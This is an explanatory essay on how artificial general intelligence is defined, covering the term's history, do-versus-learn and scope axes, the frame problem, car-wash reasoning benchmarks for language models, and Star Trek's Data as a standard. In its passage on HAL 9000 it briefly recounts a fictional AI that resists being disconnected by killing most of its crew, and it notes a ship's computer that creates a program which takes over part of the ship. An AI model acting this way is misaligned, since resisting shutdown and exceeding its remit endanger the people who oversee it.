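# Defining artificial general intelligence: what an AGI must be able to do, and whether it must operate in any context

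## What the term AGI was coined to mean and what a definition must settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine that can deal with many kinds of task and situation, including ones its makers did not plan for. The most common definition uses human ability as the standard. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes a hypothetical system with at least human-level ability on the vast majority of cognitive tasks, and adds that definitions vary. The differences have become pressing because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in September 2026 that he believes his company has reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

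### Narrow and general AI

The opposite of AGI is narrow AI, a system that performs well on one kind of task but cannot apply that ability to others. The standard example is Deep Blue, the chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not have played draughts or summarised a letter. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel put programs for medical diagnosis, driving and algebra in the same class, though they granted that some did their jobs extremely well.

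A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and then usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. One model can translate a poem, explain a contract and write software. Predicting the next word is a single task, but Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks it is special because a system has to learn grammar and a good deal about the world to do it well. Musser reports this view in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, along with the objections of researchers who think this range of abilities falls short of general intelligence.

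Generality (the range of tasks a system can handle) is independent of performance (how well it does any one of them). A pocket calculator is better than any human at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models were, in Musser's description, barely articulate and yet general. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed "levels of AGI" that grade a system's performance on a scale up to "superhuman" and separately label the system narrow or general.

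Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 to treating breadth as a yes-or-no matter and proposed five degrees of it, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks. The objection seems right, because a program that can play every board game is broader than Deep Blue but far narrower than a person, and a binary label can't place it between the two.

### How the term arose

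The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, who worried that new technology would set off an arms race that nobody could stabilise. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that equal or outdo the human brain in complexity and speed, can gather general knowledge and reason with it, and can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples included organising a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. What mattered to him was whether the machine could replace a human brain in the job at hand.

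The researchers who popularized the term did not know of Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that the working title was "Real AI", which he thought too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but preferred it to the alternatives. He also valued its echo of the "g factor", the general ability that many psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Someone pointed him to Gubrud's earlier use a few years later.

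AI research began with the goal of building a thinking machine, but in the 1970s and 1980s the mainstream of the field moved to special-purpose programs for particular problems. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he still updates, writes that many AGI researchers see AGI as a return to the original "AI", with the "G" added to distinguish it from that problem-specific work. About 40 researchers attended a first workshop in 2006, and a conference series and a journal followed. Even then, Wang notes, the participants had no agreed definition, but they shared the opinion that intelligence should be studied as a whole.

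Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research at the time, calls the term AGI "a pejorative" in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. In her view, it split the field into people doing meaningful work and people supposedly wasting their time on small problems, although some of those problems, such as game playing, later helped advance machine intelligence generally.

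### Strong AI and superintelligence

"Strong AI" is one of two other terms that people often use as if they meant AGI. The philosopher John Searle introduced it in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). He used "weak AI" for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program is a mind, which literally understands things and has other cognitive states. Searle thought strong AI was false, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* sets out his best-known case against it. His term therefore concerns whether a machine has a mind, while AGI concerns what a machine can do. The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for roughly what Goertzel means by AGI. Goertzel and Pennachin avoided the phrase partly because of Searle's earlier use, and partly because "weak AI" would have been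 an unfair name for good programs such as Deep Blue, which was strong at chess.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a machine that far exceeds people in ability. The founders of AGI research expected AGI to lead to ASI since, as Goertzel told Musser, "the human level is an arbitrary point". But many people now say AGI when they mean ASI, as Agüera y Arcas complains in the same article. For example, *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the US Marine Corps University website, treats superintelligence, AGI and strong AI as one thing, an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in every relevant domain. By that definition, a machine exactly as capable as a person would not be an AGI, and the focus on how capable a machine is obscures the question of how broad its abilities must be.

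### The choices behind a definition

Even with these neighbouring concepts set aside, considerable disagreement remains, much of it over choices that people leave unstated. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds at least three hidden parameters in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Two people can agree on every test result for a machine and still disagree about whether it is an AGI, because they have set these parameters differently.

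Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, offer the most convenient map of the main choices, though they drew it in order to argue that the field should give up generality as a goal. Their map has two axes. One separates systems that can *do* tasks as they stand from systems that can *learn* to do them. The other gives the scope of the tasks, with four options:

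- anything
- anything important
- anything humans can do
- anything humans can do that is important

The first axis affects how we judge a machine that has never seen a tax return but, after a week with the rules, prepares one as well as an accountant. Under a learning definition, the machine has just shown its intelligence, whereas under a doing definition, it lacked the ability until the week was over. The founders of the field favored learning definitions. Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that an AGI need not already be able to solve every kind of problem, as long as it could learn to solve any of them with suitable experience.

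*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) identifies a weakness in each option. Definitions based on doing refer to something observable, since one can list tasks and score them, but they measure results and ignore the resources used to achieve them. Definitions based on learning don't specify what counts as learning, such as whether a model learns when it follows a few examples in a user's prompt. A system whose training covered nearly everything might also look like a fast learner when it is only remembering. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer learning because it has a natural measure, the speed at which a system adapts to a new task, while a test of doing needs an ever longer list of benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). This advantage is smaller than they suggest, because a tester still has to choose which new tasks to time.

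The axis also does not separate definitions cleanly. Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system can do, but they include learning new skills among the required abilities. Wang describes a still weaker requirement, that a general system can try to solve any problem that someone can represent to it, with no promise of success. This requirement fits neither end of the axis.

The four options for scope overlap but don't nest neatly. Navigating by echolocation, as bats do, falls under "anything" but outside "anything humans can do" at a high level. Humans can compose limericks, but doing so may not be important. Deciding what counts as "important" requires a criterion, and Goldfeder and colleagues mention economic value and social agreement as candidates but decline to choose.

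The main definitions fall on the two axes roughly as follows.

| What makes a machine an AGI | Do or learn | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Acting well in whatever situation it meets | Do | Anything |
| Matching a fully functional android from fiction | Do | Anything humans can do, physical tasks included |
| Succeeding across all computable environments | Do | Anything |
| Matching the range of human cognition | Do | Anything humans can do, cognitive tasks only |
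| Doing the work people are paid for | Do | Important things humans can do |
| Acquiring new skills as efficiently as people | Learn | Anything humans can do |

The classification of the third row, the definition by Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is debatable. Goldfeder and colleagues count it as a definition of doing because it ultimately measures success, but an agent in an environment it knows nothing about must learn in order to succeed. The table omits the combination of learning with "anything important", which is where Goldfeder and colleagues place their own proposed goal. They do not call that goal AGI.

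Any definition that mentions people must also specify which people. On DeepMind's scale, an "emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human, and a "superhuman" one outperforms every skilled human. A 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues uses a well-educated adult as its standard. "Anything humans can do" is also ambiguous, because it may refer to what one person can do or to everything that any person has mastered. Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish the broad everyday competence of an educated person from humanity's capacity to specialise in medicine, advanced mathematics, plumbing or chess. Nobody is an expert in all four, so a machine that equalled the best specialist in each would surpass every individual who has ever lived, and it would be odd to call that merely human-level.

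A definition must also settle whether to limit the resources a system may use. A system might need a thousand attempts and a warehouse of computers to solve a problem that a person could solve in one attempt with a pencil. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) defines a system as general only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution over them (how likely each is to come up), a measure of performance and an explicit resource budget. When OpenAI's model o3 was tested on a set of abstract visual puzzles around the start of 2025, each puzzle cost about $30 in an efficient mode and could cost about $3,000 in a less efficient one, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. Some definitions take cost into account. One survey of experts, which Aguilera Briones cites, asked when unaided machines would do every task better *and more cheaply*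 than human workers. Others would limit the training. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire Internet.

Even the earliest definitions of AGI disagree about autonomy. Pennachin and Goertzel wanted a program that controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions", while Gubrud wanted something that people could use. A system that only follows instructions, however well, might meet Gubrud's definition but would not meet Pennachin and Goertzel's. OpenAI's 2018 charter also requires autonomy, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

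Over time, definitions of AGI have come to require less physical ability. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. A later proposal, often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, was that an AGI should be able to walk into a stranger's home and make coffee. Robots turned out to be bad at handling objects. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions then narrowed to mastery of cognitive tasks, and later to whatever a person could do at a computer with an Internet connection. Science News describes a further narrowing, to the economically valuable part of that computer work. Morris and colleagues count physical abilities as adding to a system's generality but don't require them. Some narrowing may be sensible, since being unable to make coffee doesn't make a paralysed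 person less intelligent, but each step also made AGI easier to achieve without any improvement in machines.

Most definitions of AGI do not require consciousness. Gubrud wrote in 1997 that his systems did not have to be "conscious", or to have any other competence that their work did not call for. Goldfeder and colleagues consider adding a third axis to their map, from observable ability to subjective understanding, but set it aside because it offers no test that a machine could fail. Someone who shares Searle's doubts could therefore accept that a machine does everything a person can do and still deny that it understands any of it. They would have a reason to reject strong AI, but the machine would still be an AGI under nearly all the definitions in the table.

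## The criterion of acting well in any situation, from Descartes to Newell and Simon

The broadest definition of AGI requires a machine to act appropriately in any situation. This criterion is centuries older than the computer, and Descartes, its best-known early defender, used it to argue that no machine could have reason.

### Descartes's two tests

In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), the French philosopher René Descartes imagined machines that looked like people and imitated human actions as closely as possible. He treated an animal's body as a machine, and he thought nobody could tell a mechanical ape with the right organs from a real one. But he believed two tests would always expose a mechanical person.

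The first is a test of speech. Descartes allowed that a machine could utter words, even suitable ones, such as a cry of pain when someone touched it in a certain place. But he thought it could never arrange words in varied ways to answer whatever people said to it, as even the least intelligent person can. He cared about flexibility, so parrots fail the test even though they can pronounce words, and people born deaf and mute pass it because they invent signs to make themselves understood.

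The second test concerns action. A machine might do many things as well as a person or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it did not act from knowledge. Descartes explained that "reason is an universal instrument that is alike available on every occasion", whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each particular action. He thought it "morally impossible", which then meant impossible in practice though not a contradiction, for a machine to contain enough arrangements for all the occasions of life. Excelling at one task therefore does not show that a machine acts from knowledge. A clock keeps time better than any person without having reason, and Descartes would presumably have judged the chess computer Deep Blue the same way.

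The argument's weak point is its premise that each action needs its own parts. In the 1930s Alan Turing described a universal machine, a single mechanism that can carry out any procedure someone can write down for it. Every modern computer is one, so the number of parts is no longer the obstacle. But a version of the argument survives, because programmers could never finish writing a separate program for every kind of occasion. A general machine needs a few procedures that work on all occasions, and the existence of universal computers doesn't show that such procedures exist.

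Language models answer almost anything that people type to them, so on a plain reading they pass the speech test, but whether passing shows reason is disputed. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, describes the same dispute about the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Some people believe that language models have passed and therefore show signs of thinking, some that they have passed without being intelligent, and some that they have not passed. The action test is closer to the any-context criterion, since it covers everything a person might have to do.

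### Newell and Simon's definition

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, made a research goal of what Descartes had thought impossible. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, published in March 1976, they proposed that a "physical symbol system" has everything it needs for "general intelligent action". Such a system is a machine that stores physical patterns as symbols, combines them into larger expressions, and runs processes that create and change those expressions. They also proposed that anything with general intelligence will turn out to be such a system. A reader can use their definition of general intelligent action without accepting either claim.

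Newell and Simon wrote that general intelligent action has the same scope as human action. The system can behave "in any real situation" in a way that serves "the ends of the system" and adapts to what its surroundings require, but only up to certain limits of speed and complexity. Almost every phrase in this definition makes "any" less demanding than it first appears.

The word "real" excludes worlds that can be described mathematically but that nobody will ever encounter. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which averages an agent's success over all computable environments, drops this restriction. The comparison with human action narrows the range further, since failure doesn't count against the machine in situations where no person could act sensibly.

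"The ends of the system" makes success depend on the machine's own goals rather than an onlooker's wishes. This alone would make the definition too easy to satisfy, since a machine whose only goal was to stay where it was would succeed nearly everywhere. Newell and Simon's reference to human scope rules out such a machine, because people have many different ends. The requirement to adapt does too, since it excludes machines that behave the same way whatever happens around them, though it doesn't exclude any situations.

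Newell and Simon require only that appropriate behavior "can occur", so the machine must be capable of it but need not produce it reliably. A machine that handled a situation well on one attempt in three would arguably meet their criterion.

Under the limits of speed and complexity, the machine need not handle situations that move too fast or have too many parts, just as a person need not be able to dodge a bullet to count as intelligent. Newell and Simon gave no figures for these limits, so a critic could object that a defender might blame any failure on them. But the limits concern only how hard a situation is, not its subject. They don't excuse Deep Blue's inability to summarise a letter, because a letter is neither fast nor complicated. The machine must still be able to find something sensible to do in any situation that is slow and simple enough for a person to handle, whatever its subject.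 This is a strong requirement, but much weaker than acting well in every conceivable situation, which arguably no mind can do.

A recent restatement of the criterion also has limits. Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, defines an AGI as a computer that can adapt to an "open environment" with limited computing resources and that satisfies certain principles, which he leaves for researchers to settle. In an open environment, the problems are not fixed in advance, and past patterns may stop holding. Xu expects performance to improve only while the environment is fairly stable, and he accepts that no system can do well if the future is nothing like its experience. The main difference from Newell and Simon is that Xu requires learning, whereas they required suitable behavior without saying how the machine should acquire it.

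### Why the criterion is attractive

One attraction of the criterion is that it excludes collections of separate tricks. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, had many rules for working out which bacterium was making a patient ill. John McCarthy, another founder of AI, points out in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* that it had no way to represent the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow inside the body. His second example is a simple program with a rule that counts a sealed container as sterile once no living bacteria remain inside. The program can sterilise the container by killing the bacteria one at a time, but it can't work out that heating the sealed container would kill them all. More rules would let either program answer more questions, but it would still fail on the next one its programmers hadn't anticipated.

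The criterion also doesn't require a list of tasks. Developers can train a system for the tasks on a list, and Xu observes that a system can solve many problems without having learned anything, since its programmers may have told it how. Similarly, Newell and Simon noted that when ordinary software has a task of limited scope, its designers can foresee all the variations, so it's hard to see how much of the intelligence is the machine's. That question becomes pressing when people want computers to act as their agents and handle "the full contingencies of the natural world" on their own.

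People also judge one another this way. A nurse who starts work at an unfamiliar hospital isn't given a complete list of what might happen, but her colleagues expect her to find out where the supplies are and who signs for them, and to notice by herself if a fire door is blocked.

Without a list, however, a tester can show that a machine fails but can never finish showing that it passes, because nobody can test it in every situation. In Descartes's action test, for example, the tester waits for the machine to go wrong.

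### The frame problem

To act well in an unforeseen situation, a machine has to tell which facts matter. In 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a small, technical version of this difficulty, which became known as the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* uses the example of a robot making tea to explain the wider difficulty.

Suppose the robot stores its knowledge as sentences and works out everything else by logic. One sentence states that moving an object changes the object's position. The robot takes a white cup from the cupboard. It can now deduce where the cup is, but it can't deduce that the cup is still white, because none of its sentences states that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged. Its designers could add that sentence, but they would then need others for the cup's weight, the date and so on. Each extra sentence would record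 that one action leaves one property unchanged. For *M* actions and *N* properties they would need almost *M* × *N* of these sentences, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties would require nearly 100,000.

The remedy was to assume by default that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence that it doesn't. This rule can't be expressed in classical logic, in which a new fact never cancels an old conclusion. Researchers therefore developed "nonmonotonic" logics, which allow new facts to cancel old conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

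Now suppose that a spoon was resting in the cup. When the robot lifts the cup, the spoon moves too, and the robot has to revise its belief about where the spoon is. A robot that knew as much as a person would have an enormous number of beliefs to go through if it checked them all each time it turned a motor. Most programs of this kind instead update only what their goal directly involves, and a robot that did so would lose track of the spoon. The robot needs to check only the relevant beliefs, but which ones are relevant depends on what it is doing. Taking out the cup matters for making tea because the robot can now fill the cup, and for cleaning the cupboard because the shelf under the cup is now clear.

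The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the question of when to stop thinking "Hamlet's problem". He held that anything a creature knows could be relevant to anything else, so it is never safe to stop. Faster searching doesn't help much. A search engine can quickly find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but someone first has to realise that both are relevant.

One reply is that people miss things too, as novice chess players know, so a rough boundary around what to consider should be good enough. Newell and Simon's limits would allow for this. Fodor answered that even a rough boundary has to go somewhere, and the reply gives no way to decide where. He seems right, because human fallibility lowers the standard a machine must meet but provides no method for meeting it.

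Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, argues that philosophers have stretched the term "frame problem" to cover objections to AI that are only superficially related to the original problem. McCarthy remarked that "the term has been variously used, but I had it first". The any-context criterion raises the wider problem, because designers trying to meet it have no fixed set of actions and properties to work from.

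### Dreyfus on relevance

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticized AI research from the 1960s onwards, thought the difficulty showed that the whole approach was mistaken. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalls that Marvin Minsky expected a few million stored facts to give a machine common sense. Dreyfus replied that the real problem was knowing which facts were relevant in a given situation, not storing them.

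Minsky's solution was to give the program "frames", each of which describes a typical situation, such as a birthday party, and lists the facts that normally matter in it. But before the program can use the birthday frame, it has to recognise that it is at a birthday party, and for that it needs another frame, and so on without end. Dreyfus says that researchers avoided this regress by working in "micro-worlds", artificial settings in which they decided beforehand which few features could matter. The techniques they developed there never carried over to everyday life.

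His own account draws on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. In his view, people perceive a world already organised around their needs, interests and bodily skills, rather than taking in neutral facts and then calculating which ones are important. What someone learns about a city changes how its streets look to them, so once they know it well they don't consult stored facts about it.

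Dreyfus found a possible mechanism in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work on rabbits. In Freeman's model, a hungry rabbit sniffs around until it finds food, and connections in its brain then strengthen according to how well the food satisfied its need. Later, the smell of a carrot puts the brain into a state that prepares the rabbit to eat, without the rabbit first identifying the smell and then working out whether it is relevant.

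The regress argument is convincing against programs that recognise situations by explicit rules. Dreyfus applied a similar criticism to Rodney Brooks's robots, which kept no internal model of the world and responded directly to their sensors. They had no beliefs to go out of date, but they responded only to a fixed set of features, so their designers had still decided in advance what could matter. It is less clear that only a creature with a body and needs can avoid the regress. In Freeman's model, the brain avoids it by learning, which adjusts the whole network a little with each new experience. An artificial network might learn in a similar way without a body or needs. Dreyfus himself asked whether a digital computer could model such a brain.

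### McCarthy on context

McCarthy spent his career on the logical methods that Dreyfus thought hopeless, but he ran into a similar obstacle. He wrote *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* in 1986 to replace a Turing Award lecture that he had given in 1971 but never published. In it, he considered the problem of generality "almost as unsolved as ever".

McCarthy wanted a database of common sense that any program could use. But whenever someone wrote down a general fact, a critic could think of a situation in which it failed. Birds can fly, except for penguins, dead birds and birds with their feet encased in concrete, and nobody can complete the list. Even for "the book is on the table", a critic could ask what may lie between the book and the table, or how much gravity a spacecraft needs before anything in it can be "on" anything else. McCarthy concluded that "there simply isn't a most general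 context". Writing every fact in a very general form doesn't solve the problem, because the statements become too long for convenient everyday use.

McCarthy, in *Notes on Formalizing Context* (1993), tried to make this idea precise. He wrote *ist(c, p)* for the claim that proposition *p* is true in context *c*. In the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories, Holmes is a detective. In the context of US legal history, Holmes is a Supreme Court justice. But someone who makes a claim of this form is also speaking within some outer context, *c′*, so its full form is

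*c′ : ist(c, p)*

and *c′* has a context outside it too. A program that is working in one context can step outside it and drop one of its assumptions. The words "on" and "above", for example, take gravity for granted. People nevertheless managed to imagine weightlessness long before anyone travelled in space, although Jules Verne got the details wrong.

McCarthy considered this endless series harmless, whereas Dreyfus thought his regress was fatal to symbolic AI. The difference is that Dreyfus's program needs the wider context before it can do anything, while McCarthy's can continue in its current context and step outside only when an assumption fails. This suggests a workable reading of the any-context criterion, that the machine must be able to leave its current context when it has to, because no store of knowledge can cover every context if none is the outermost. But the machine must also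 detect that an assumption has failed, which raises the problem of relevance again, and McCarthy admitted that when and how a system should step outside its context is "entirely an open subject".

### How far language models have changed the difficulty

A language model learns from text which considerations tend to go together, without being given rules about which facts matter in a kitchen. As it produces each word, it calculates how much weight to give each part of the preceding text. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), which examines machine learning from a Heideggerian point of view, grants that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, appear to have solved the mechanical problem that Dreyfus identified. It objects that they only calculate relevance and do not care about anything. But the any-context criterion concerns behavior, so this objection counts against a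 machine only if not caring makes it act badly.

Some researchers already use language models to identify what is relevant in a situation. Earlier work had shown that a small model of a situation, built for one task, can replace one too large for any mind to search, but had explained little about how a mind arrives at the small model. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) describes a procedure that uses language models to pick out what is relevant and build the small model when it is needed.

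*ProRAC* (2025) tested language models on reasoning about actions and found that they still made some familiar errors. They sometimes failed to update the state of an object, missed indirect effects, or overlooked conditions that an action required. A robot that forgot the spoon in the cup would be missing an indirect effect.

In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four told him to walk, though the car has to be there to be washed. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that the online discussion soon turned to the frame problem.

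Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built 1,145 questions of this type, such as one about a plan to refuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of them. Wu and colleagues deliberately kept questions that caused failures, so the result doesn't show how often models fail in everyday use. More importantly, models that had noticed the problem but gone along with the plan anyway could often state the relevant fact when asked without the distracting task. They had the knowledge but did not apply it, which is the distinction Dreyfus drew against Minsky.

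A correct answer can also mislead, because a model that always recommends driving will get the car-wash question right. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore tested ten models on 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden constraint. If the errand is to buy a gift card at the car wash, for example, walking is fine. They scored each model by its selectivity,

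*S = p*<sub>A</sub> *− p*<sub>R</sub>

where *p*<sub>A</sub> is how often it chooses the option that the constraint calls for when the constraint applies, and *p*<sub>R</sub> is how often it chooses the same option after the edit. A model that always says "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0. Human raters scored 0.867, a slightly generous figure because their agreement also decided which questions stayed in the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.876 and the other nine models between 0.410 and 0.843. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint that applied, but it acted on an absent one 18% of the time.

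Li and colleagues also tested seven open models with the car wash at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Each model's preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, whereas distance would have made no difference to a model that understood that the car must be there. The need for the car only shifted the whole curve towards driving, so these models treated the decisive fact as one consideration among several.

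A model's answer can also depend on the rest of its prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 trials when its prompt contained only reasoning instructions. When the same instructions were part of a long prompt from a working product, it answered correctly in 0% to 30% of trials, depending on the version.

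These studies predate GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may do better. Newell and Simon's definition allows for limits of speed and complexity, but those limits don't excuse the errors, because the car-wash question is very simple and doesn't call for a quick answer. The errors are arguably still compatible with the definition, which requires only that the right behavior "can occur", since that behavior occurs every time under one prompt and rarely under another. Anyone who expects an AGI to be as dependable as a competent newcomer needs a stricter definition.

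## The fully functional android as a standard

People sometimes point to an example of AGI instead of defining it. A natural example is Lieutenant Commander Data, the android (a robot in human form) who is second officer of the starship Enterprise in the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. His captain can send him into almost any situation that a human officer could handle, so he seems to show what a machine that met the any-context criterion would be like.

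### What Data can and cannot do

A philosopher's essay in The Conversation uses Data, the android in Star Trek, to illustrate general intelligence. He flies the ship, reasons with his captain about the best course, cooks, plays poker, fights on alien planets and does physical labour. He also copes with situations nobody prepared him for. Tom's Guide's *What Star Trek can teach us about the pitfalls of AI chatbots* gives two examples. In the episode "Clues", aliens agree to wipe the crew's memories of them instead of destroying the ship, and Data has to hide all the evidence from his shipmates. In "Redemption, Part II", he disobeys a direct order and fires at an apparently empty region of space, which reveals a hidden enemy ship.

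Data is far beyond any person in some respects. *Evil Doctor, Ethical Android*, by Grech, Scerri and Zammit, gives his storage capacity as 800 quadrillion bits (about 100 petabytes) and notes that he can't get drunk. A machine could therefore fall well short of Data and still match a human being.

His failures mostly involve humour, emotion and judging other people. In "The Outrageous Okona" he asks a simulated comedian to teach him to be funny, but the simulated audience laughs at whatever he does. In an early poker game he folds because it doesn't occur to him that Commander Riker might be bluffing. In the episode "In Theory" he writes a program for romance and starts a relationship with a crewmate, Jenna D'Sora. When she leaves him because nothing she does can make him happy or sad, he tells her that he will delete the program.

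Some of these episodes show a missing feeling and others show bad judgment. D'Sora's main complaint is that Data feels nothing for her, which better behavior wouldn't have changed. At the poker table he predicted his opponent wrongly, which counts against him under a criterion about acting well. Human officers misjudge bluffs and partners too, so one lost hand wouldn't matter, but Data's mistakes cluster in a single subject. They also happen in situations slow and simple enough for an ordinary person to handle, so they can't be put down to Newell and Simon's limits of speed and complexity.

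On a strict reading, Data does not operate in every context. People who consider him an obvious AGI must be using a weaker standard, one that allows a general machine to be incompetent in a few areas. A definition based on learning would be even more lenient if he could close those gaps with practice, but the series is ambiguous about whether he can. He tells his captain that he has learned to be creative "when necessary", but he acquires emotions only when he installs a chip in one of the later films.

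### Removing one feature at a time

Suppose everyone agrees that Data would be an AGI. If *F*<sub>1</sub> to *F*<sub>n</sub> are all his features, they have agreed that

*F*<sub>1</sub> and *F*<sub>2</sub> and … and *F*<sub>n</sub> ⇒ AGI

This is a sufficient condition. It doesn't imply that an AGI must have any particular feature on the list, just as the fact that a cathedral is a building doesn't imply that buildings need spires.

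One way to find out which features matter is to remove them one at a time and ask whether the remaining machine is still an AGI. This method is limited because people can only answer by using a definition they already hold. Even if they answer no, the missing feature may not be strictly necessary, since something else might have done the same job.

Removing the android body leaves something like HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). HAL appears mostly as a camera lens. He talks easily with the crew, plays chess, discusses art and pilots the ship. He is better than Data at reading people, and he watches two astronauts' lips through a window and learns that they are thinking of disconnecting him. He has no hands or legs, but he can still act physically because he controls the doors, the small repair craft and the life support, which he uses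 to kill most of the crew. A program that only exchanges text would be closer to an intelligence with no means of acting. The killings are not evidence that HAL lacks general intelligence, since definitions of AGI concern ability, not good conduct.

If the machine also has no goals of its own, it resembles the Enterprise's computer, which answers spoken questions, operates the ship and generates simulated worlds, but normally waits for someone to ask. In "Elementary, Dear Data", the ship's engineer asks it for an opponent who could defeat Data, and it creates a version of Sherlock Holmes's enemy Moriarty who gains control of part of the ship. At least in fiction, a machine without goals can be very capable.

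The ship's computer lacks initiative. Data found the hidden enemy because he followed up something nobody had asked him about. A broad standing instruction, such as to keep the ship safe, might make the computer do the same. This suggests that autonomy can mean either choosing one's own goals or working for weeks without supervision on a goal that someone else set. Pennachin and Goertzel wanted the first. A machine that did only the second could arguably still be "highly autonomous" in the sense of OpenAI's charter, and Gubrud's definition would cover the ship's computer as it stands.

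Consciousness is harder to remove from the standard, because nobody knows whether Data has it. The Conversation distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like, from access consciousness, which is the ability to use information in reasoning, speech and action. The two can separate in people with blindsight, who may report seeing nothing on the left, yet reliably pick up a pen there when asked. The essay describes Data as an extreme case. He probably doesn't enjoy the scent of a rose or feel pain, but he has access consciousness and is generally intelligent.

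The philosopher Ned Block used Data to argue that people may be unable to discover whether such an android is conscious, an argument Grech and colleagues summarise under his term, the "harder problem of consciousness". People have reason to think other people are conscious because they behave alike and have the same kind of brain. Data behaves like a person but shares none of the brain processes that accompany human consciousness. If consciousness depends on how a system's parts work together, he may be conscious, and if it depends on biology, he may not be. He behaves the same way in both cases, so observing his behavior can't show whether he is conscious.

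This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to require consciousness for AGI, because they could no longer say whether Data himself would qualify. The requirement is also unnecessary if a machine needs consciousness to behave as flexibly as a person, since a thorough test of behavior will already exclude unconscious machines. If a machine can be that flexible without consciousness, the requirement is about something other than ability, as Searle's "strong AI" was, and gives no reason to withhold the term AGI.

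The table applies the main definitions to the three cases, assuming that each machine can do what its stories show.

| What makes a machine an AGI | HAL, without an android body | The ship's computer, without goals of its own | Data, without consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting well in whatever situation it meets | Only where it has equipment to control | Only if users' instructions count as its ends | As close as the conscious Data |
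| Matching a fully functional android | No | No | Yes |
| Succeeding across all computable environments | Possibly, since a human shape is irrelevant | Possibly, if it pursues the reward it is given | Unaffected |
| Matching the range of human cognition | Probably | Probably | Yes, if gaps in social judgment are tolerable |
| Doing the work people are paid for | Yes for work that needs no hands | Depends on the autonomy required | Yes |
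| Acquiring new skills as efficiently as people | Unclear, since the film shows little learning | Unclear | Yes, apart from social skills |

The last column shows that none of these definitions requires consciousness. They disagree far more about whether an AGI needs a body or goals, so people who name Data as their example may mean quite different things by AGI.

### Ability and moral status in "The Measure of a Man"

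The episode "The Measure of a Man", first broadcast in February 1989, concerns how people ought to treat a machine like Data. Commander Bruce Maddox, a scientist, wants to dismantle him to build more androids. Data tries to resign, but Maddox objects that Data is the property of Starfleet, the service they both belong to, and the dispute goes to a hearing. Captain Picard represents Data, and Riker has to argue against his friend. DeCandido (2011) recounts in *Star Trek* that Riker has Data bend a steel bar, removes his forearm and finally switches him off, which establishes that Data is a machine, a point nobody had denied.

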